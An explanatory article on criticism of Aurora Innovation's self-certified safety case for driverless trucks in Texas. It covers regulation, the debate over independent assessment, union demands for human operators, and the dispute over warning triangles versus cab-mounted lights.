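# Criticism of Aurora Innovation's self-certified safety claims and transparency

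## How Aurora decides that its trucks are safe, and what the law requires

Aurora Innovation is a Pittsburgh company that runs heavy trucks without a human driver on highways in the southern United States. It installs its self-driving system of hardware, software and data services, the Aurora Driver, in Class 8 trucks (the heaviest American weight class) from established manufacturers. The company decides for itself when those trucks are safe enough to drive without a human, using a written argument called a safety case. Safety researchers, unions and journalists object that no independent body has to check the argument and that the public sees little of the evidence for it.

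Aurora (2021) published an outline of the argument, the Safety Case Framework, on 17 August 2021. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) followed in March 2025, when the company was "on the verge of closing" its case for the route between Dallas and Houston. On 1 May 2025 Aurora announced that it had closed the case and begun regular driverless deliveries on that route. By then its trucks had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas*. Within weeks, at a truck maker's request, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. The service has still grown. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, reported a network of ten routes in July 2026 and a plan for roughly 200 fully driverless trucks by the end of the year.

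### One branch of the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Aurora's starts with the claim that "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." Five broad claims, which the company calls principles, support it. The vehicle must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient against misuse and unavoidable events. Aurora itself must keep improving and be trustworthy. Aurora divides each principle into narrower and narrower claims until they are specific enough for somebody to produce evidence for them.

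Aurora's principle of continuous improvement, numbered G3, commits the company to evaluating and resolving every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk. One claim under it, G3.1, reads, "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." These indicators are measurements that may give early warning of trouble, and Aurora offers hard braking as an example. A single hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate of hard stops suggests that something has changed and should prompt an investigation. Aurora mentions test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments as evidence for claims of this kind. For hard braking, one would expect records showing that the company logs the rate, that somebody reads the logs, and that a past rise led to an inquiry.

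G3.1 gives no numerical limit for hard braking and leaves the supporting evidence to establish how much is too much. This vagueness is deliberate. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), a conference paper from Aurora, explains that the framework specifies what the company must show and leaves its engineers to decide how. The paper gives the example of a claim, under the trustworthiness principle, that Aurora continually reviews prevailing industry standards and documents its adherence to them. The claim names no standards, so that Aurora can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. This is sensible engineering management, but it limits what readers can learn from the published framework. The first version included the top four levels of claims and none of the evidence, so readers could see what Aurora had set out to show but not what it would accept as sufficient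 evidence.

### From framework to closed safety case

The framework is a general set of claims that Aurora adapts into a separate safety case for each use. Aurora (2022) calls this first phase tailoring. A case for driving with a human operator behind the wheel had about 200 claims, one for driving without an operator had almost 500, and one for driverless trucks that customers own and run had about 550. Tailoring can also remove claims. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) gives the example of a claim that only qualified operators can access the vehicle keys, which is irrelevant once there is no operator. It is replaced by claims about what the truck does by itself when a part fails, such as pulling over to a safe stop.

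Aurora then assigns each claim to a team, which gathers product evidence and process evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence is meant to show that people produced the product evidence with enough rigour, review and independence, and Aurora says it may include "informal internal audit reports".

In the last step, once a team is confident in its evidence, Aurora itself assesses whether that evidence satisfies the claim. The Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders and executives, receives an update on the cases every quarter. It can approve or reject a case, and it can attach conditions to an operation or postpone it. Its members include the heads of functions such as software, hardware and operations, who are also responsible for the risks arising from their own functions. The chief executive is accountable for safety overall.

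When a safety requirement passes its test, Aurora closes the corresponding claim. When a requirement fails, the board discusses the risk, and the company resolves it, mitigates it or ultimately accepts it. A closed safety case can therefore contain risks that the board knows about and has accepted. Accepting some risk is not improper in itself, since no vehicle is free of risk and Aurora claims only that its trucks are "acceptably safe", but the meaning of that claim depends heavily on who decides which risks to accept.

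Aurora closes its safety case when it judges that the evidence is sufficient for a defined set of conditions. At launch, these included sustained winds of no more than 25 miles an hour, with driverless operation in bad weather to come later. Aurora must keep the case closed as it adds routes and changes software. It must close the case before a driverless launch, but the release process also covers business and legal risks.

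Trucking Dive reported that Aurora had publicly committed to launching in April 2025 while it was still finalising its safety case. This does not show that the date determined Aurora's safety judgement, since a company tracking several hundred claims can forecast fairly well when the last of them will be ready. But outsiders could not tell whether the date was a sound forecast or a deadline that the safety case had to meet.

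### What federal law checks

The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which have defined test procedures and pass-or-fail criteria. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Aurora starts with trucks that their makers have already certified.

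None of the standards tests how well software drives. Beuse and Lieu say this too, and add that the developer remains responsible for defining and ensuring the safety of its vehicles. So when critics call Aurora's safety claims "self-certified", the term slightly overstates how much the law requires. A manufacturer certifies that its steering and brakes meet federal requirements, but no such requirement exists for the driving itself, so Aurora both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

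NHTSA encourages developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment covering twelve topics, and the *Driverless Safety Report* is the fourth edition of Aurora's. Crash reports to the agency are compulsory. Before the launch, Aurora also shared its safety case with NHTSA, with the federal agency that oversees trucking companies, and with several Texas agencies, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. The law did not require Aurora to share it or to wait for the agencies' opinion before launching.

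This may change, but slowly. In July 2026 NHTSA announced work on the first national performance standard for automated vehicles, supported by a three-year partnership, and an update to federal guidance from 2017. In October the Department of Transportation was still working on its updated rules (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

The proposed BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May 2026, would require makers of automated trucks to certify, through a safety case, that their systems are at least as safe as a truck with a human driver. This test is more definite than "acceptably safe", but the makers would still do the certifying. The law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that this approach may raise questions about how regulators will judge whether a safety case is adequate. The full House never voted on the bill, and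 Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress begins in January.

### Texas law at the launch and since

There was little federal law on the subject, and as of May 2025 Texas had chosen not to fill the gap. Under *H.B. No. 3026*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2021, a short chapter of the transportation code exclusively governed automated vehicles, and state agencies could not add rules of their own. A vehicle had to be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law, and be registered and insured. Texas required no permit, and owners could choose whether to identify a vehicle to the state as automated. The state therefore neither examined Aurora's evidence before the launch nor required the company to make a formal statement about it.

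The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, also of 2025, replaced those rules. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. To get it, the company must acknowledge in writing that its vehicles meet six conditions. Five carry over the earlier requirements, and the sixth is that a vehicle can bring itself to a stable stop if the driving system fails. The company must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for how police, firefighters and ambulance crews should deal with the vehicle.

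If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it. Neither the statute nor the application that TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes requires a safety case, test results or an outside assessment, so Texas accepts the company's word on safety. There is no fee, and the authorisation does not expire.

The new law lets Texas act against unsafe trucks after they launch, but does not have the state assess their safety beforehand. If the department finds that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, it can move to suspend, restrict or revoke the authorisation. It must first set out its evidence and give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem. The company can end the matter by certifying in writing that it has fixed the problem and explaining how. If the company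 appeals, it is entitled to a hearing within 60 days of the department's final determination, and the authorisation is automatically reinstated if no hearing is held in time. The law also gives Texas a list of operators and a way to stop them, neither of which it had in May 2025.

### Aurora's case for its method

Aurora says it relies on an argument for safety, rather than a record of safe miles, because the miles needed are out of reach. In 2021 it quoted the research organisation RAND, which had calculated that proving reliability by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. If a fleet averages *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than *r*, that chance must fall to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/*r* miles. At one fatal crash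 per 100 million miles, roughly the American figure for human drivers, the fleet would need some 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Aurora had 1,200 driverless miles when it announced its launch, on top of its supervised testing. It also argues that any change to the hardware or software would reset the count to zero.

Aurora tests rare events in simulation and on closed tracks. It turns common situations from the road into simulations, varies the uncommon ones, and uses NHTSA's catalogue of crash types to build those its trucks have never encountered. On closed tracks it collects data on people lying in the roadway, which its trucks had not encountered in a live lane. It also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022, and reported that the Aurora Driver would have prevented all 29 in which it could have been driving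 the vehicle that started the collision. The result is encouraging, but Aurora ran the simulations itself, and a sample of crashes that humans caused cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make.

A written argument also helps by showing where something is missing. Beuse and Lieu write that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia" and that a claim without evidence is baseless. When they worked through UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, they found that it deliberately left out road tests of prototypes under human supervision. Aurora was then running such tests every day, so it wrote its own claims to cover them. Aurora uses the same approach to separate known dangers from unknown ones. It knows that its system cannot handle icy roads, so it keeps the trucks off them. Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder to address, and Aurora concedes that they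 remain part of the risk it carries.

Safety cases predate Aurora and are used in nuclear power, aviation, rail, medical devices, and oil and gas extraction. When Aurora published its safety case framework in 2021, no law required it to, and Aurora said that no other company then operating in its industry had published one. It has since added an outside audit of its safety management and an advisory board of outside experts.

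The company has been less consistent about whether safety cases should be compulsory. Beuse and Lieu wanted every developer to share its safety case openly but thought it "inadvisable" to mandate one, because a legal duty could turn honest self-examination into box-ticking. But in January 2026, Interiano welcomed two bills in Congress that would address safety cases. Interiano wrote in *Driverless, not ruleless*, published on Aurora's website, that the industry had been asking for "clear rules and strong oversight", but did not ask for an outside body to approve a safety case before a launch.

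## Whether a company's own safety case can replace an independent check

Aurora makes the final judgement that its own safety evidence is good enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer who worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, argues in *Independence and Safety* that a company cannot reliably make that judgement alone, however sincere its staff are. His essay, a draft section of a book planned for September 2025, is about robotaxis in general and does not examine Aurora, although he suggests in a footnote that readers also look at the review boards of "robotruck" companies.

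### The argument from incentives

Koopman imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering and must decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The head of engineering will get a huge bonus if the approval comes on time. An assessor who refuses will lose the job and, if the head of engineering can arrange it, any future in the industry. Koopman admits that he combined so many pressures for effect, but thinks a small fraction of them would probably be enough to corrupt the result.

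Koopman argues that the people above the head of engineering are also under pressure to launch. Even the chief executive will lose the job if a late launch holds up the next round of funding. When a system is fairly safe but not safe enough, everyone in that chain can gain by launching and hoping that the serious crash comes after they have collected their bonuses or sold their shares. The fear that a bad crash would expose an unsafe vehicle may therefore not be enough to stop the head of engineering from launching one.

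Fatal crashes are rare enough to make this a better gamble than it sounds. Suppose a fleet had ten times the human rate of fatal crashes, or ten in every 100 million miles. By the same formula that gives the 300-million-mile figure, its chance of driving its first million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. Its managers would probably see a clean record for some time, and could sincerely take it as proof that they had been right.

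So Koopman wants the process to include someone who loses nothing by saying that a deadline must be postponed. He thinks this would also help managers. If a company cannot launch without a favourable independent assessment, the pressure to meet the date becomes pressure to pass the assessment, and executives who postpone the launch are less exposed to blame.

Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, argues instead that the company's commercial interests favor caution. Krisher (2024), in *Driverless trucks are coming to the road before fully self-driving Teslas*, reported his view that putting an insufficiently safe vehicle on the road "kills everything else", and that Aurora would not compromise on safety even if this delayed its profits. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, was then struggling after a serious crash. In April 2024, Aurora planned to start driverless deliveries late that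 year, but it did not start until April 2025. The delay is some evidence that Aurora does not launch just to meet a schedule, though outsiders cannot tell from it how the company settled the last doubtful claims.

Both men describe real incentives, and which is stronger depends on timing. An unsafe truck might well ruin Aurora eventually. But a flaw that causes one fatal crash in ten million miles could take years to show in a small fleet, and Aurora had told Wall Street analysts to expect a profit by late 2027 or early 2028, which would require thousands of trucks. The incentive Urmson describes gives Aurora a strong reason to avoid the dangers it can see. It offers less protection when Aurora sincerely overrates weak evidence, and an outside reviewer would be most useful in that case.

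### What makes a reviewer independent

Koopman calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular result, beyond their duty to use sound professional judgement. Competence matters because a company that wants approval can pick reviewers who will not notice what is missing. His example is a machine-learning system reviewed by a board whose members understand operations well but know little about machine learning.

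ISO 26262, an international car industry standard on hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics, defines four levels of independence for people who check safety work. At levels I0 and I1, the checker is a different person from the one who produced the work. At I2, the checker comes from outside the team that produced it, and at I3, from outside the department.

Koopman considers these levels a start, but they assume a traditional car company whose managers want a real answer and assign someone capable of giving one. Even at I3, the assessor can work for the same chief executive as the people under review and own shares in the same company. Koopman describes an assessor who is under no orders to say yes, but whose stock options, worth a few million dollars, will become worthless if the company fails to deliver on time. That assessor could meet I3 and still not meet his definition of independence.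 A close friendship with the person under review could also compromise an assessor's independence.

UL 4600, the voluntary standard that Beuse and Lieu compared with Aurora's own claims, goes further. As Koopman describes it, assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They must not have helped develop the system, and their line of management must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. A consultancy can therefore help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but it can't do both and remain independent.

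Even an independent review achieves little if managers can ignore it. Koopman asks whether the assessor puts the opinion in writing, and whether a negative opinion blocks the release or is only a guideline that management regularly overrides. He suggests that when a company points to an advisory board, journalists ask whether the board has an absolute veto.

### Koopman on Aurora, and his own interests

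Koopman's remarks on Aurora itself are milder than the essay. "Everything I see indicates they're trying to do the right thing," he told Krisher in 2024 about Aurora and its rivals, adding that the devil was in the details. He agreed that self-driving trucks could in theory be safer than human drivers, who get distracted or impaired. He objected that the company decides when its trucks are safe and the regulator can only "judge them after the fact". Carnegie Mellon University's profile page *Philip Koopman* includes his later remark to The New York Times that, from a safety point of view, "nobody knows how it's going to turn out" with Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas. He does not accuse Aurora of carelessness in these remarks, which could all be true even if its trucks were very safe.

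In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a House subcommittee that federal vehicle standards and voluntary self-assessments, the kind of document Aurora publishes, were "wholly inadequate" for regulating vehicle software. He also expected frequent software updates to overwhelm a regulator that relies on recalls.

Koopman was the primary author of UL 4600, so he is partly recommending his own work. According to The Org's *Michael Wagner*, he and Wagner also founded Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh firm that sells safety testing and validation for autonomous systems. The Org's *Phil Koopman*, an undated profile, lists him as its chief technology officer. GBH's *Philip Koopman*, evidently written later, describes him as a consultant and emeritus professor, and it is unclear whether he still had a stake in the firm by 2026. Compulsory independent assessment would bring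 business to firms like Edge Case Research. That does not make his reasoning wrong, but he wants assessors to disclose this kind of interest.

### Aurora's answer

Aurora replies that outsiders do check its work. In June 2024 it commissioned the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its Safety Management System, the policies and routines by which it finds, decides on and follows up safety risks. The auditors spent two months reviewing documents and evidence and interviewing Urmson, the leaders of the safety organisation and randomly selected employees. Aurora announced a favourable result. The auditors praised the company for making its safety organisation an independent function and for acting on outside advice, and Aurora later reported their conclusion that its team "goes above and beyond industry guidance".

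Under Aurora's policies, nobody is disciplined for raising a safety concern, and any employee may report a problem that could ground the fleet. In its audit, TÜV SÜD looked for evidence that Aurora's safety programmes operate in practice. If they do, an Aurora engineer with doubts is much better placed than Koopman's imaginary assessor. But these policies help people who already have doubts, and they do not change what anyone stands to gain from a launch.

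TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's organisation months before the company closed the safety case for its first driverless route. It used guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group to which Aurora belongs. The audit supports the safety case's claims about safety management, but it offers no direct evidence on whether a truck will brake for a person lying in its lane. Koopman's testimony cites the same AVSC document as an example of what regulators should require, so the guidance's industry origin is less of a problem than it may seem.

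Aurora also has an external Safety Advisory Board. Nat Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer, announced its first seven members in *Our updated safety report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board* (2021), and wrote that they would offer an outside perspective on the company's approach and feedback on how it manages risk. By March 2025 the board had five members and met with Aurora every month. Adrian Lund, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, chaired it. The other members were a former head of NHTSA, a former Boeing chief pilot, an aviation executive and the director of a safety association for trucking companies.

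People of this standing have reputations to protect, and monthly meetings suggest their role is more than decorative. But Aurora chose the board's members and does not mention giving them a veto. None of the five short biographies in its report refers to machine learning or software safety. The original board included Victoria Chibuogu Nneji, then a lead engineer at Edge Case Research, but she was not on the 2025 list. Board member Jeff Runge may be a demanding critic, but in Aurora's *Leading with safety in conversation with former NHTSA administrator* he said he was "very bullish" on autonomous driving and called a strong safety case the basis of a strong business.

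The rest of Aurora's answer is its work on industry standards, which it expects to inform federal rules eventually. In *Guiding the Industry*, Beuse (2025) describes an AVSC best practice that Aurora helped to write. It focuses on the lowest-level claims in a safety case, which are detailed and need hard evidence. This should help outside assessors, since a vague claim gives them little to test. Beuse also writes that Aurora validated its decision to launch through its own Safety Case Framework, which Koopman would call grading one's own homework.

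### An outside review of the safety case

In June 2026 an outside firm, Edge Case (the current name of the company that Koopman co-founded), reported on the safety case itself. Aurora had hired it in the first quarter of that year. Over three months Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself, and measured them against NHTSA's safety elements, UL 4600, ISO 26262 and AVSC guidance. It found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained", and the claims "backed by hard facts".

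This review is Aurora's best evidence against the charge that nobody outside the company checks its argument, but it came about a year after the launch, too late to inform it. The announcement does not state how many claims were sampled or describe any weakness the reviewers found, and no full report appears to be public. One would expect a three-month review of a case this size to find something to correct.

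Sampling is normal in an audit, but it limits what a favourable result can establish. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* (2026) describes the sample of evidence as representative. If five of roughly 500 claims rested on poor evidence and the reviewers picked 50 claims at random, they would have a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. Reviewers who focused on the claims whose failure would be most dangerous would do better, but Edge Case has not explained how it chose its sample.

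Urmson also sits on Edge Case's board of directors (Aurora, *Chris Urmson*). Edge Case disclosed this in its announcement and said that he has no part in choosing projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. That may well be true, but Koopman's definition concerns incentives, and a firm has an obvious incentive to please a paying client whose chief executive helps to oversee it. The disclosure meets one of UL 4600's requirements, but the announcement does not mention outside accreditation of the assessor's independence, which UL 4600 also requires.

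Independent checks are difficult partly because the field is small. Urmson earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Koopman taught and Wagner worked on autonomous vehicles. An expert named Roy told the radio station KJZZ that there are "very few experts if any who aren't working at these companies". It is therefore hard to find someone who is both competent and independent, as Koopman's definition requires.

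Aurora had other options, such as TÜV SÜD, which has worked on safety cases for two other developers. Waymo's *Independent audits* (2025) describes TÜV SÜD's review of how the robotaxi company manages its safety case programme, and Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD* reports that TÜV SÜD validated the safety case evaluation phase at Gatik, a truck developer. The Waymo audit concentrated on processes, so Edge Case may have examined Aurora's actual claims in more depth than TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's. Torc, a rival truck developer, brought in Edge Case while still working towards commercial service, which leaves more time to act on criticism (Torc, 2025).

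The table compares Aurora's internal board with its three outside checks.

| | Safety Review Board | TÜV SÜD audit, 2024 | Safety Advisory Board | Edge Case review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | High on the product: heads of software, hardware, operations and other functions | Experienced certification firm; auditors' qualifications not disclosed | Strong on road safety, trucking and aviation; no machine-learning specialist evident | Specialist in autonomous systems; reviewers' qualifications not disclosed |
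| Freedom from incentive | Low: members answer for the functions under review | Moderate: outside firm, but Aurora commissioned it | Moderate: outsiders whom Aurora chose; pay and shareholdings not disclosed | Limited: Aurora is the client and its chief executive is a director |
| Coverage of the safety case | Whole case, through regular updates | Indirect: safety management only | Overall approach; access to the evidence not disclosed | Whole structure, sample of claims |
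| Power to stop a launch | Yes | None | Not disclosed | None over the 2025 launch; later releases not disclosed |
| Published findings | Not disclosed | Summary only; full report not disclosed | Not disclosed | Summary only; full report not disclosed |

The only body known to have the power to stop a launch is made up of people who run the departments under review. The table omits PACCAR, the outsider that has most visibly changed how Aurora operates. Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. PACCAR had leverage because Aurora needed its trucks, but it is a business partner with its own interests.

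Companies could face a stronger outside check without needing a government licence. In his 2023 testimony, Koopman asked Congress to require companies to certify their own conformance to the industry's standards, including UL 4600. Because UL 4600 calls for independent assessors, a company could not honestly certify conformance without using them. Aurora is closer to this than the term "self-certified" suggests, since it has already paid an outside firm to measure its safety case against UL 4600. But the verdict, "substantively aligned with industry best practices", is looser than conformance to a named standard, and Aurora can decide for itself whether to commission another review.

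Compulsory assessment would also be hard to carry out consistently. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), published by the engineering society SAE International, notes that systematic ways of evaluating these safety cases "remain underdeveloped". Two competent and honest assessors could read the same 500 claims and disagree about whether the evidence is enough. The paper proposes comparing each argument with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, and judging the quality of evidence by a structured procedure. Until assessors share a method like this, their verdicts will depend heavily on private judgement, as Aurora's does now, though the assessors could at least be people with less to gain from a launch.

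## Why unions want binding rules and a human in the cab

Koopman would keep the safety case but have someone else assess it. The unions want the government to set the test, and they want a trained person in every cab.

The Teamsters represent 1.3 million workers in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, many of them truck drivers. On 9 June 2026 Cole Scandaglia, one of the union's legislative officials, asked a Senate subcommittee for a binding framework that goes beyond "un-benchmarked and amorphous fully self-certificated regimes", which the union regards as "box-checking exercises" in place of oversight (*Testimony of Cole Scandaglia*, 2026). The testimony does not name Aurora, but the description largely fits, because Aurora itself decides whether its trucks are "acceptably safe", and that phrase is not a benchmark. Beuse and Lieu of Aurora had also complained of box-ticking, but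 to argue against making safety cases compulsory.

Scandaglia denies that firm rules would stop the technology. States began passing truck safety laws in 1913, Congress gave a federal commission power over truck safety in 1935, and the first federal vehicle standard followed in 1967. Trucking grew throughout that period. The union also opposes letting railway companies use "in-house metrics, data, and reporting" to decide whether they have met a safety target. Its objection to self-certification is therefore not limited to driverless trucks, although its members' jobs are at stake on the railways too.

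### The demand for a human operator

In May 2025, as Aurora began driverless deliveries, the Teamsters urged Texas lawmakers to pass House Bill 4402, which had cleared the House Committee on Transportation and would have required trained human operators in autonomous vehicles. Texas did not adopt the requirement, and the law it passed that year lets authorised companies carry goods with no human driver.

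Robert Mele, who leads the union's Houston council, said that the trucks could not drive in most bad weather and would "never match having a human behind the wheel". His point about weather was fair at the time, but this was more a limit on Aurora's service than a danger, since Aurora kept its driverless trucks off the road in those conditions. Mele offered no evidence that the trucks would never match a human driver. The union also opposed a second bill, which it said would make it harder to hold autonomous-vehicle companies liable after a crash. This objection is more relevant to self-certification, because when no regulator approves a truck beforehand, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few outside pressures on the company's judgement.

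The Teamsters have since taken the demand to Washington. According to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators*, they want a national standard requiring a human operator with a commercial driver's licence in every autonomous vehicle.

The Transport Workers Union (TWU), which mainly represents transit, airline and rail workers, agrees. In the union's mid-2025 *Transportation Technology Newsletter*, vice president Curtis Tate called human operators "essential" on trucks, buses and trains. Its president, John Samuelsen, expected driverless truck companies to "cut corners". The newsletter's example is the robotaxi company Cruise, which it accuses of trying to cover up the facts of a 2023 crash that seriously hurt a pedestrian. Although the example concerns Cruise rather than Aurora, it is the TWU's best argument against self-certification, because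 a regulator that relies on a company's word needs the company to be candid when things go wrong.

### What an operator would and would not fix

The unions tend to make the safety argument and the jobs argument together. Brent Taylor, a Teamsters leader in Dallas, called a human operator "common sense" and went straight on to drivers' mortgages and medical bills. But either argument could succeed without the other. Drivers would still lose work if Aurora's trucks were proven safer than human drivers, and finding every displaced driver a better job would not stop Aurora from approving its own safety case. The unions' interest in jobs does not refute their safety argument, but it helps explain why they prefer requiring a human operator to independent assessment, which would not keep drivers employed.

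Safety would depend less on Aurora's self-certification if a human operator were in the cab. The operator could take the wheel in some of the failures that a safety case missed, and could deal with a fire or a breakdown. Aurora's safety case for driving with an operator needed fewer than half as many claims as its case for driving without one, which suggests how much safety depends on the operator.

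But Aurora would still decide whether it had enough evidence for those claims. An operator does not review test results and cannot tell from the cab whether a software update made the truck worse at detecting pedestrians. Operators may also struggle to stay attentive. Scandaglia's testimony describes this problem on trains, where engineers now spend much of a trip supervising software that controls the throttle. When the software fails, they get control in a difficult situation with little or no warning. The union fears that long stretches of supervision will erode engineers' skills, so it proposes minimum periods of manual driving. A truck operator with nothing to do for most of a 200-mile highway run would face the same difficulty, with a few seconds to react at highway speed.

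Some crash-victim groups have asked for a more limited requirement. Understanding AI's *Driverless trucks are coming and unions aren't happy about it* (2025) reports that they wanted regulators to make companies keep a human driver for longer while they gathered more safety data. A temporary requirement fits the safety argument better than a permanent one, provided someone other than the company decides when the data are good enough.

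### How Aurora's leaders answer

Urmson rejected the Teamsters' demand in December 2025. He told Axios that truck driving is "a very dangerous job" with "lots of health issues", and that drivers could move up into dispatch or running terminals as cheaper freight made the industry grow. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, puts deaths connected with trucking at more than 5,000 a year. That is a good reason to want safer trucks, but it does not show that Aurora's are safer or answer the complaint about who decides.

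Aurora's president, Ossa Fisher, told Domonoske (2025), in *Is the future of trucking self-driving big rigs?*, that the truck is safer than a human driver, has backup systems, and has been through tests of "everything possible going wrong". Aaron Isaacs, a Teamsters driver, objected in the same broadcast that no technology works all the time. His objection is weaker than it sounds, because Aurora does not claim that its technology always works. Fisher's claim about testing is still too strong because, as Aurora concedes, no company can test for dangers nobody has thought of.

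On jobs, Fisher said that companies already struggle to hire drivers and that anyone driving a truck today will be in demand until retirement. Asked how much of trucking could eventually be automated, she said that such vehicles "will be fully autonomous", without giving a date. These statements could both be true if the change is slow enough for today's drivers to retire before the work disappears. Fong reports a new driver shortage and rising wages in 2026, which gives some support to Fisher's claim about demand. Scandaglia doubts that new jobs would be as numerous or pay as well, and neither Fisher nor Urmson offered figures on this.

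### The warning-triangle dispute

The public cannot see the evidence behind these arguments, but a government agency has examined Aurora's evidence on one narrow question and published its assessment. When a heavy truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, in front of and behind it. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do this, so Aurora and Waymo, which then had its own trucking programme, asked for a five-year exemption that would let them use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees trucking companies, published notice of the request in March 2023 (FMCSA, 2023).

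The law allows an exemption if it would probably be at least as safe as following the rule. The companies' evidence was two studies from 2022. In Waymo's study, 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track in Virginia. In Aurora's, sensors on a truck parked beside Interstate 45 in Texas recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted to the lights or the triangles.

The TWU called the request a "misuse of the waiver and exemption process", BusinessLIVE reported. Another union, the Amalgamated Transit Union, asked how the lights would work on a truck that was on its side, on fire or without electrical power. Families of crash victims were divided. The Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups opposed the request. But the Institute for Safer Trucking, which many bereaved families support, pointed out that triangles blow over and that drivers risk their lives placing them. In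 all, 25 comments supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. PACCAR, the truck maker that later wanted a person back in Aurora's cab, supported it.

FMCSA refused in December 2024. Its notice, FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), objects partly to the breadth of the request, which would have covered every present and future operator of such trucks and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The rest of the notice is a close reading of the studies:

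- Neither study measured how motorists react to a stopped truck with no warning device at all, so neither could show whether they were reacting to the lights or simply to the truck.
- Aurora tested its lights for about 64 minutes in total, eight minutes in each of eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness.
- More motorists responded to the lights than to the triangles overall, but slightly fewer did so in five of the eight combinations.
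- People parked the trucks and switched on the lights, so the studies did not show that a self-driving truck would do either.

In Waymo's study, all 12 drivers who came upon the triangles after a curve in daylight noticed the truck, compared with 9 of the 12 who came upon the lights. The agency called the result for the lights significantly worse. This is weak evidence because the study had so few drivers. If the two devices were equally good, all three misses would still fall in the lights group by chance about 11 per cent of the time. But the study was also too small to show that the lights were at least as safe as the triangles, which the companies had to show.

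Aurora sued in January 2025 and launched that spring without the exemption. Its technology chief, Sterling Anderson, told Understanding AI that the company could comply by having somebody reach a stopped truck within ten minutes. That works for one truck but is expensive for a fleet spread over 200 miles of road.

### The same studies, a different answer

In October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver. Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. The agency renewed the waiver three times, although the law reserves waivers for "unique events". The terms in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) are much stricter than those Aurora and Waymo had requested. They specify the colour, height and brightness of the lights, require backup power, keep the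 trucks mainly on Interstate highways, and make companies report crashes and malfunctions. Other companies can use the waiver if they certify that they meet its terms. Companies can mark their reports as confidential, so the public may not see them.

The agency explained its change of mind in a letter to Aurora dated 8 April 2026. The narrower terms do answer several of its earlier objections, and it had invited a narrower request when it refused. It also read the studies differently. FMCSA (2026) called the lights' worse results on straight roads immaterial, since the differences were less than 0.4 per cent. It added that nobody had established how much triangles improve safety, and that without this knowledge the two studies "reasonably support" the lights. The agency had counted thin evidence against Aurora in 2024, but now counted the lack of evidence for triangles in its favour. The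 letter does not address the missing comparison or the 64 minutes of testing, and it lists promoting innovation among the reasons for the waiver.

Aurora did have new data when it applied for a five-year exemption that month. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) reports that during the first waiver 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles, with the lights on for nearly ten hours and, to Aurora's knowledge, no faults. No stopped truck was involved in a collision while using them. These figures are mildly encouraging about reliability but are very weak evidence about collisions, because ten hours without one can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above roughly one every three hours and twenty minutes. Aurora again relied on the two studies from 2022 for evidence of how motorists react.

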